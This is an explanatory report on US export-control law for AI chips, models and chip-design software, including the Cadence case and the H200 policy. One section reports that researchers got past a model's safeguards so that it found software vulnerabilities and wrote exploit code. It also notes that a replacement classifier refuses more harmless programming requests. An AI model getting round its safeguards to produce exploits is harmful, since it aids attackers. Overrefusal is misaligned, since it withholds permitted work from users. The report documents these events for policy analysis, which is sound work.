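An American developer that sends closed weights abroad presumably still has to observe the general controls on weapons and military-intelligence uses and on recipients on the Entity List. For leading American models, the loss of controls on the weights themselves may be small, because developers guard those weights for commercial reasons. The loss is larger for models trained abroad on American chips, since BIS gave up its claim to control those weights and now depends on controlling the chips.

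### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law for the first time to restrict who could use an AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable is for the general public and has safeguards that block requests for help with hacking, among other things. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

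On June 12, Anthropic received an order to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the order as an "is-informed letter" signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The EAR allow BIS to use such a letter to tell a company that particular transactions need a license. The letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS does not have to publish it as a rule. Outsiders know its wording only through Anthropic, lawyers and journalists. Months later, Harris and Cho still wrote in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing on issues for Congress, that Commerce had "reportedly" imposed the controls.

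The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, regardless of their country or what they used the models for. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) refers to "foreign nationals", and Mayer Brown to foreign persons. The difference matters for permanent residents, whom the EAR generally treat as US persons.

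Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the network company Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept their preview access to Mythos. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

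The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With their method, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit.

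Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, though, the order denied China nothing it did not already have, at least as far as the Amazon findings went. BIS had exempted weaker closed models from 4E091 on similar grounds. The government's better argument is that a method for getting past one safeguard might lead to methods for getting past more. Fable runs on the same underlying model as Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. A foreign intelligence service that found a general way around Fable's safeguards would have gained access to much of Mythos's capability.

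### Reactions and the end of the order

Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the government's priorities in a post quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*: "Some things are simply more important than revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation."

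Some people suspected other motives. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February the president had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, described analysts and technology experts as surprised by the order. The known facts do not settle the motive, but the letter applied to only one company even though Anthropic reported that a competitor's model could do the same thing.

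The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), which cites the letter itself. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions gained access. The letter also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but it did not mention an exemption for Fable.

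A third letter ended the controls on June 30. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its statement that a license was "no longer required" for exports, reexports or in-country transfers of either model, including deemed exports. Fable was available worldwide again the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

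Anthropic had made concessions. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon method in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, which cites a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick tied the end of the restrictions to commitments of this kind.

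Since then, Anthropic has restricted who may use Mythos, though export law has not specifically done so. By June 30, Anthropic had restored access for a set of American organizations and was still coordinating with the government on its other Glasswing partners, some of them foreign. The government therefore kept some influence over who had access without a license requirement. Another AI developer released new models on June 26 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Mayer Brown mentions no order in that case.

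### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce cited two legal bases for the June 12 letter. One was a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

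Mayer Brown sees problems with both. The letter treated the model itself as controlled technology, which BIS had never done before. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter did not name one. The EAR's own definition includes the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, long before the word could have referred to AI models. The military-intelligence provision names particular countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Japanese.

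The largest problem is that the letter treated use over the internet as an export. BIS's 2014 opinion had taken the opposite view of programs that customers use online without downloading, and that opinion was still on the agency's website when Mayer Brown wrote its analysis. If BIS already had this power, the Remote Access Security Act would not be needed for models. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the order before the end of the month, which left little for the court to undo.

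Mayer Brown also offers a narrower interpretation that would be easier to defend, in which BIS was concerned with what the models could produce. Working exploit code is software, and sending it to a user in another country looks much more like an ordinary export than answering a question does. But that interpretation would justify blocking certain answers, as the new classifier does, and not banning every foreign user. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, using a classification that the EAR reserve for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which models the government was worried about.

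If the Commerce Department's theory held up, any online AI service with foreign users might need licenses, as might any American company whose foreign employees work on such a service. BIS did not build on the theory in its November rule on remote access.

### AI companies' own bans

Users in China had trouble getting American models long before June 2026, because the leading developers chose not to serve them. OpenAI's products are unavailable there. Anthropic's terms exclude a list of countries, but in September 2025 the company found that some groups were getting around this through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It therefore extended the ban to any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the organization operates, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).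 In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic cited legal, regulatory and security risks as reasons for its regional limits and named distillation as a concern.

A revised version of this policy took effect on November 12, 2026. The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) corrects reports in some Russian media that it was a new ban on Russians. An organization registered in Russia may not use Anthropic's services even if its staff work abroad, but a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may use them. The policy also applies when customers use Anthropic's models through cloud companies.

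Anthropic's test and the government's tests therefore exclude different people. A Chinese citizen who works for a carmaker in Stuttgart can use Fable under Anthropic's policy but could not have used it under the June order. An American who works in Texas for a subsidiary of the Hangzhou company cannot use Fable under the policy but could have used it under the order, at least if the order covered only foreign nationals, as Anthropic described it.

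Anthropic's ownership policy and BIS's headquarters rule can also give different results for the same company. Suppose three Chinese companies each own 20 percent of a start-up headquartered in Singapore. Anthropic's policy would exclude the start-up because companies from an unsupported region own 60 percent of it in total. Under the headquarters rule, a supplier could probably sell it chips without a license because it is headquartered in Singapore and has no single parent.

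A ban in a company's terms is broader than the law but easier to escape. The company can close an account or sue for breach of contract, while BIS can seek fines and refer cases for prosecution. The company can also change its terms at any time. The export rules generally would not stop a competitor with looser terms from selling answers to the Hangzhou company, unless the competitor knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

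### Distillation

A developer can distill a stronger model without the model's weights or its owner's cooperation, and it can spread its questions over many accounts. IFP estimates that distillation cuts the American lead roughly in half, which shows why it worries supporters of export controls.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026). Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not in itself illegal. The dispute is mostly about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic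 restrict using their models' answers to build competing models.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both views could be right for different models, since a developer that relies heavily on distillation will tend to stay behind the model it learns from, and the Chinese companies also have large research teams.

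Export law covers little of this. The EAR regulate items, and the answer to a mathematics question is not a controlled item. To control such answers, BIS would have to classify ordinary text as controlled technology, and much of that text would already be public. The Entity List does not cover them either, because answers over the internet have generally not counted as items.

The May 2025 policy statement comes a little closer because it covers services by US persons that help with training, but it too depends on knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. Distilling a general-purpose chatbot does not reveal such a purpose to the supplier, and the company doing it usually does not give its real name.

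Even 4E091 would not have prevented distillation. It controlled the weights of the stronger model, which a distiller does not use. It could have applied to the distilled model if the developer trained it abroad on American chips, but distillation takes less computing power, so the training could easily have stayed below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### What a provider can find out about a user

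Each of these restrictions requires the provider to know something different about its customers, and some of it is very hard to find out.

| What the provider has to know | Restriction that depends on it | How the provider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user is | OpenAI's and Anthropic's country bans | Internet address and billing details, which a user can disguise |
| The user's nationality | The June 2026 order | A passport or similar document |
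| Who owns the customer | Anthropic's ownership ban, BIS's control on data centers abroad | Company registers and the customer's own statements |
| What the user is doing | Controls on weapons and military-intelligence uses | Prompts and answers, if the provider can see them |
| Whether the user trains a model on the answers | Terms of service | Unusual volumes or patterns of questions, since the training happens elsewhere |

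Nationality is a poor basis for controlling an online service. A provider could demand passports, but it would have to collect them from every American user too, because it cannot know in advance which users are foreign. With business accounts, the provider sells to an employer and may not know which employees log in. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

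The letter of June 26 avoided the problem by approving organizations and exempting their foreign employees, so Anthropic only had to know which organization an account belonged to. That is feasible for a hundred or so selected partners, which the company can vet individually. It would be much harder for Fable, where most users have never dealt with anyone at Anthropic.

Ownership checks are only partly effective. A provider can look up a large customer's shareholders, but investigating a small company that pays by credit card costs more than the provider earns from it. Dishonest customers can also use a front company or buy access from a reseller that does not check its customers.

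Providers can learn more by watching how people use a model, and this is the only one of these methods that might reveal distillation. When Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, it began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days to look for misuse. Business customers disliked this, and OpenAI introduced a service in August 2026 that retains no data. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic has since begun letting business customers store the data on their own servers. Anthropic's automated systems will check the data for signs of cyberattacks and alert both the company and the customer, but Anthropic will not be able to read it. Anthropic designed those checks to find cyberattacks, and a distiller's individual questions can look harmless.

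The negligence standard in the House version of the Remote Access Security Act would give these limits legal consequences. If BIS used the bill's powers to require licenses for some foreign users of AI models, a developer that had asked users only for an email address could no longer defend itself by saying it did not know who they were.

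## Software licenses, technical support and technology agreements

Chinese companies that design their own chips often use American electronic design automation (EDA) software, which lays out a circuit and simulates whether it will work. The supplier usually sells a license for a set period. The customer downloads the program, receives a key that unlocks it, and gets updates and help from the supplier's engineers while the contract runs, all without a physical shipment that has to pass through a port.

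BIS does not regulate such a contract as a whole. What counts is each thing the customer receives under it.

| What the customer receives | How the EAR treat it |
|---|---|
| The program | Software, so a download from abroad is an export |
| An update | Software again, so a new export |
| A key that unlocks or renews the program | Since December 2024, classified like the program itself |
| Unpublished designs, manuals and advice | Technology, if the information is necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item |
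| An engineer's work | A service, generally outside the EAR unless it transfers technology, a US person is supporting certain uses, or the engineer is servicing an illegally exported item |

Whether any of these exports needs a BIS license depends on the same triggers as for a chip.

### Deemed exports

A company makes a deemed export when it releases technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* excludes object code, the machine-readable form in which companies distribute most programs. Under the definition of "release" that JD Supra reprints, a foreign person can receive technology by inspecting an item in a way that reveals it, or through a spoken or written exchange, so a conversation with a Chinese national in a California office can be an export to China.

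A Chinese engineer on a work visa at an EDA company in San Jose can run the company's finished software without causing a deemed export. If a colleague shows her the source code or explains an unpublished production process, US rules treat that as an export to China. The company needs a license only if sending the same material to China would require one. The rule generally stops applying to her once she becomes a permanent resident.

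In December 2024 BIS extended its deemed-export exemption for advanced chip technology to high-bandwidth memory technology (Friedman and O'Casey 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The San Jose engineer could therefore work on a restricted memory design without a license under these controls, but her employer would need one to email the same files to Shanghai. If she later returns to China, she takes what she has learned with her. The exemption leaves employers to protect that knowledge through confidentiality agreements and their own security.

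### Software keys

The legal status of software license keys was unclear because a key is often only a short file or a string of characters. Suppose a Chinese chip designer buys a three-year software license in 2023, and BIS puts the company on the Entity List in 2025. When the license expires in 2026, the designer already has the program and needs only a new key. The supplier could argue that a key is not chip-design software and needs no export license.

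BIS ruled out that argument in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect on December 2, 2024. A new section 734.19(b) gives a key, including one that renews an existing software license, the same classification as the software it unlocks. A key for hardware takes the classification of the corresponding software. In the example, the supplier would need a BIS license to send the 2026 key, even though the original download was lawful. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* likewise concludes that a renewal can need a license when the customer's circumstances have changed.

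BIS named chip-design tools as one reason for the rule, but the rule applies to any software or hardware that works with license keys. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the rule as a notable change that treats keys as new exports of the underlying software, while BIS called it a clarification. If the rule only clarified existing law, suppliers that renewed software licenses for listed companies before December 2024 may have broken that law.

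The rule works best for subscriptions, because the customer has to keep renewing them. It has much less effect on keys that never expire, and it does not cover keys that unlock dormant features in a product the customer already uses, for which BIS has separate policies. BIS asked for comments on whether the rule should cover other ways of controlling access. A customer who runs a design tool on the supplier's servers may not need a copy or a key, and BIS's 2014 opinion did not treat such use as an export of the program.

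### Engineers who help Chinese chip plants

Chip factories need engineers to install, adjust and repair their machines. In October 2022, BIS began requiring a license when US persons "support" the development or production of certain chips in China. The restriction now centers on plants that make "advanced-node" chips. According to Friedman and O'Casey, these include logic chips with non-planar transistors or a production process of 16/14 nanometers or less, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and working memory above a certain density.

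This restriction goes further than the controls on items because it can apply when the machine is outside the EAR, for instance when an American repairs a Japanese machine in a Chinese plant. But BIS made an exception for people who work for American or allied companies. Kelley Drye's *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* explains that the exception covers individuals, not companies. An American engineer employed by a Dutch equipment maker can therefore service its machines in Shanghai without a license for her own work. She would need one to do the same job as an employee of the Chinese chip plant.

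The restriction does not cover most of the local staff American suppliers rely on. A Chinese citizen who works in Shanghai for an American company's subsidiary is not a US person, and neither is the subsidiary, because it is organized under Chinese law. BIS can still act if that employee hands over controlled software or technology. It can also use General Prohibition Ten, as it did against Cadence Design Systems, which forbids anyone to transfer, use or service an item they know was exported in violation of the rules.

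### The Cadence case

Cadence, based in San Jose, supplies EDA tools to chip designers around the world. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and settled a parallel case with BIS. The customer in both cases was China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which is under the Central Military Commission. BIS had put NUDT on the Entity List on February 18, 2015, for using American processors in its Tianhe supercomputers, which US officials believed helped simulate nuclear explosions.

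After that date, Cadence's Shanghai subsidiary, Cadence China, kept supplying the university under the name Central South CAD Center (CSCC). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 sales and loans between September 2015 and September 2020, worth $45.3 million:

| What Cadence supplied | Transactions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Design hardware, sold | 10 | $22.0 million |
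| Design hardware and related software, on loan | 22 | $9.9 million |
| Ready-made circuit designs | 7 | $10.8 million |
| Design software | 17 | $2.6 million |

Selling these products was a violation only because of who the customer was. They were subject to only the lightest controls, and Cadence could generally have sold them to an unlisted Chinese company without a BIS license.

Cadence's customer database listed CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. BIS found that this address does not exist, but that 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), a sales executive told a NUDT professor in January 2016 that future projects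 could use the name CSCC or any other name. In October 2019 a manager had a weekly email recalled and resent without its reference to the Chinese military.

The disguise did little to hide that the customer was NUDT. Staff emailed software keys to people at NUDT addresses, and the university was a named party to several contracts from 2017 and 2018. Technicians installed machines on the campus, which one of them described as a "military based campus". On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer, the only one it had until 2019, had emailed staff in the United States and China that sales to NUDT would now need a license.

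Several senior people outside China also had reason to ask questions about CSCC. In August 2016 a vice president in charge of the Asia-Pacific region complained that Cadence was losing business because it had stopped shipping hardware to CSCC over an unpaid bill. He described CSCC as a designer of chips for the Tianhe supercomputer. Sales of more than $43 million followed. When he mentioned the Tianhe link again in 2017, a senior vice president replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs. Let's sign them up." In April 2020 a credit manager wrote that there was "literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Finance staff treated this as a credit problem, and another $15.6 million of exports went ahead.

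Prosecutors did not allege that all of these executives knew CSCC was the university. They found that some staff in China had concealed this from others, including compliance staff. Money was probably part of the motive, since commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of one sales executive's pay in 2020. In January 2019, Cadence had asked CSCC, the front company itself, for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved.

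Cadence's lawyers discovered CSCC's link to the university in 2020, when a change in the rules on military customers led them to review the company's Chinese accounts. They found no public record that CSCC existed, and saw the university's email addresses in Cadence's files. Cadence ended the relationship on September 10, 2020.

Within weeks, however, Cadence agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that was not yet on the Entity List. Cadence checked that Phytium was a separate legal entity, verified its addresses and obtained a written assurance about its customers. But the head of CSCC had already told a Cadence executive that CSCC was "effectively" Phytium. Another employee wrote that the two were "the same customer but just located in different city/province". Cadence moved software and circuit designs to Phytium's account between November 2020 and February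 2021. The transfer was illegal, even though Phytium was unlisted, because Cadence had reason to know that the original exports to CSCC had broken the rules. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium on March 31, 2021, eight days before BIS listed it.

Almost ten years passed between the first unlawful sale and the settlement, about half of them after the sales had ended. BIS sent Cadence a subpoena in February 2021, and a grand jury sent another in November 2023. BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million. The criminal penalties totaled $117.8 million, made up of a $72.5 million fine and forfeiture of $45.3 million, the value of the exports. Because each agency credited some of what Cadence paid the other, Cadence paid about $140.6 million in total, roughly three times the value of the exports. Cadence also accepted three years' probation and two audits. NUDT and Phytium did not immediately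 respond to requests for comment, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025).

Cadence admitted to willful violations in the criminal case, but BIS relied mainly on "reason to know", including awareness of a high probability. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* presents this as a response to members of Congress who had complained in 2024 that BIS was not using the full definition of knowledge. The precedent is less useful against a supplier with few records, since BIS could show what Cadence had reason to know because Cadence's staff had written so much down.

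### Why these agreements are hard to police

Customs officers could not have noticed most of the software and circuit designs. Exporters of some products that contain advanced chips must file shipping data with the government even for transactions under $2,500, according to Kelley Drye. A download produces no such filing, only an entry in the supplier's own system. Cadence had procedures for cutting off newly listed customers, but gaps in its system let Huawei, the chip manufacturer SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron keep downloading programs at various times between 2016 and 2021. BIS charged these downloads as violations, although Cadence had not sent the keys needed to use most of the programs. Withholding the keys limited use of the software even after Cadence failed to block the downloads, which is a good argument for controlling keys.

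A software license can also pass to another company without a physical shipment. To transfer CSCC's circuit designs, Cadence had to change the customer records and replace the list of contacts, which nobody outside Cadence and the two companies would have had a reason to notice. Name checks are a weak defense against such transfers. BIS did not add CSCC to the Entity List until June 2022, more than seven years after it listed the university, so a supplier that searched the list for "CSCC" before then would have found nothing.

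Continuing support gives a supplier a reason and an opportunity to learn who its customer is, but also a reason to keep serving that customer. When Cadence considered taking back its loaned machines in November 2020, the sales director in China warned that the customer was using all of them, and a vice president answered that the priority was to keep the customer happy. General Prohibition Ten makes it harder to withdraw, because it covers removing and transporting an illegally exported item as well as servicing it. A supplier would probably want BIS's permission even to collect its own machine if it had been exported illegally.

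Investigators then have to reconstruct the relationship, and much of the evidence may be in China. Cadence gave the government records it had collected outside the country. It did not receive full cooperation credit, partly because it did not obtain some employees' messages or arrange interviews with certain staff in China. Its criminal fine was still 20 percent below the maximum.

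## Rules relaxed, suspended or left unenforced

Since early 2025, the US government has itself loosened some export controls. It left one rule unenforced, suspended another, and made licenses easier to get for chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200. It also added no companies to the Entity List for more than a year and let an AI company in Abu Dhabi receive advanced chips without licenses.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

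The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. The rule put 18 close partners in a first tier, whose companies could get the most powerful chips with few obstacles. China, the other D:5 countries and Macau were in the bottom tier and remained shut out. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, counted 120 countries in between. Buyers there would have needed a license, and BIS set quotas for these countries. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per customer a year were exempt. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that large data-center operators could instead seek one of two types of general authorization. One drew on a national quota, and the other limited how a company could spread its computing power around the world.

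Sellers had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule until BIS formally rescinded it. The Commerce Department argued that the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies (ABC News, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*). BIS also objected on diplomatic grounds that the rule had relegated trading partners to "second-tier" status (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*). The European Commission, which wanted every EU country to be able to buy chips without limits, welcomed the decision. Nvidia and AMD had warned that some countries might turn to Chinese suppliers.

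Kessler promised a replacement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised the administration that month to keep country tiers in it in some modified form. The administration pulled back one planned replacement in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that on July 14 Kessler told Congress the administration no longer intended to replace the rule. Two weeks later Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that dropping the rule without a replacement had created loopholes (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

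It is reasonable to object that the rule was too broad, since BIS's later concerns about diversion led it to add five countries rather than 120. But that objection does not explain why BIS put nothing in the rule's place for eighteen months. The quotas would have given BIS some control over many of the chips that went to Johor and Batam during that time.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

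The May 2025 announcement left sellers unsure how much of the headquarters rule still applied. The rule had originally covered both tiers of advanced chips in section 744.23 of the EAR, but the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the part for the stronger tier, 3A090.a, to section 742.6. A seller could conclude that this part had lapsed. On that reading, the Hangzhou company's Frankfurt subsidiary no longer needed a license for an H100 but still needed one for a lower-tier chip, because that requirement had stayed in section 744.23.

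The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected this reading in its guidance of May 31, 2026. It reasoned that the requirement for Chinese-owned companies predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so its promise not to enforce the newer requirements had never applied to that requirement. Some lawyers had understood this from the start. The summary on Mondaq, written soon after the May 2025 announcement, lists companies with a Chinese parent among those that still needed licenses everywhere. Still, Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* describes "industry-wide confusion" that could have led to inadvertent violations. Warren's letter cites press reports that Beijing may have obtained thousands of high-end chips because of an oversight.

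The guidance did little about chips that had already arrived. It let "bona fide" data-center operators whose activities otherwise complied with the EAR continue to use, store, service and dispose of them "until further notice". BIS did not define "bona fide" or explain the reprieve. It referred sellers to its procedure for reporting their own violations but set no deadline. A seller that had misread the 2025 announcement probably could not plead lack of knowledge, because it knew who owned the buyer and was mistaken only about the law.

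BIS also did not mention renting. An operator that took the May guidance as permission to continue learned only from the November rule that its largest lease might have been a violation since 2023.

### H200-class chips for China

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. In January, BIS changed its rules to move such chips to case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X also falls just under the limits for that review.

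Kessler defended the policy by saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, partly defended the sales. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips even if they lag behind, so the American ban had been helping Beijing achieve this. ITIF also pointed out that Nvidia had moved on from Hopper, the H200's generation, to Blackwell and was about to release Rubin.

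Critics have focused on how many chips the rule would allow into China. Exports of each chip to China may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that this cap would allow about 890,000 chips, based on a little under two million domestic sales in the previous year. Those 890,000 chips would have about as much computing power as ChinaTalk counted in all of China's domestic AI chips in April 2026. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) reached a similar figure, which it said was more than twice what Chinese factories would make that year.

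### How BIS could check the conditions

To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify that it meets a list of conditions. BIS promised to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but named none. Some of the evidence is in the United States, where BIS can demand it, and some is in the buyer's data center in China.

| Condition | What the exporter supplies | What BIS would need to check it |
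|---|---|---|
| The chip is under the performance limits | A US laboratory's test of each shipment | The laboratory's results |
| Exports to China stay within 50 percent of US shipments | Its own shipment figures | Company and customs records |
| US customers do not wait longer, and no factory capacity moves away from them | A certification with supporting data | Order books and the chip factory's production plans |
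| No military or weapons use, and no listed parties | A confirmation | Lists of names, and inspections in China |
| The buyer screens its own customers | A description of the buyer's procedures | The buyer's customer files |
| Remote users from China and seven other countries are on a list | The buyer's list | The buyer's user accounts |
| The site is secure | A description | A visit |

The laboratory test is the firmest of these. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample instead of every chip, but it chooses the sample itself. The requirement also allows the United States to collect a 25 percent tariff, because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and the chips have to enter the United States before they go to China.

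The 50 percent cap can also be checked, though this is harder than it sounds. BIS measures the cap in TPP, for each product, from the chip's first US sale to the date of the application. For a single model, this is the same as counting chips: if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000. The cap therefore rises as US sales continue, and any US sales before the year IAPS used would raise its estimate. Only chips for use inside the United States count toward the US total, and American cloud companies also run data centers abroad, so BIS would have to know where they finally installed their chips. If server makers apply separately from Nvidia, only BIS can add up their exports.

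The condition on factory capacity requires the exporter to prove what would have happened if the exported chips had not been made. Making an H200 uses TSMC production capacity that might have gone to a newer chip for an American buyer. Nvidia knows its own orders, but whether TSMC could have switched its lines, and for whom, is a matter of judgment.

The conditions on users are the weakest. A buyer such as Alibaba rents computing power to other companies, and its customers change constantly. The exporter lists the "intended" remote users when it applies, using information from the buyer. The conditions do not clearly require an update when a new customer signs up. The exporter has a commercial interest in the sale, and only the buyer can see who logs in.

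The rule also contains a limited control on AI models. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. The buyer also may not let military users or listed companies use such a model remotely. Read literally, the first condition would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing an open model that it trained on H200s, since anyone could then download the weights. Enforcing it would require BIS to show which chips trained a particular model, and a developer with both H200s and Huawei chips could deny having used the H200s.

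CNAS calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". The subtitle of McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* also uses the word "unenforceable", and IAPS concludes that sales will also help prohibited military users. "Unenforceable" is a fair description of the conditions on what happens inside a Chinese data center, but it is too sweeping for the laboratory test and the cap, which BIS can check largely from American records.

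### What Washington approved and what arrived

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). If all ten had received the maximum, the total would have been a million chips, more than IAPS's estimate of the cap.

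Few of the licensed H200s reached mainland China. In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were negligible even though more buyers had licenses. ByteDance and Tencent received the first shipments in August, when Beijing loosened its own block on imports. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports.

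Nvidia's accounts allow a partial check on these reports. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips reported to be in storage, the average price would be $4,000, far less than a data-center chip sells for. Either the 600,000 figure is too high, or Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters or has yet to make them.

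On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, but she did not explain why. The H200 was by then two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and the Trump administration had never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips there.

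Beijing has therefore held back H200s more effectively than any condition BIS attached. This fits ITIF's premise that Beijing prefers domestic chips, but lifting the American ban did not bring many Chinese buyers back to American hardware. For now, the critics' worry about quantity has not come true. But the chips in Hong Kong have already left the United States, so BIS can no longer stop them by refusing an export license if Beijing changes its mind.

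### The Affiliates Rule

For most of its history, the Entity List applied only to the companies named on it, so a separate subsidiary of a listed company could usually buy what its parent could not. On September 30, 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more by listed parties.

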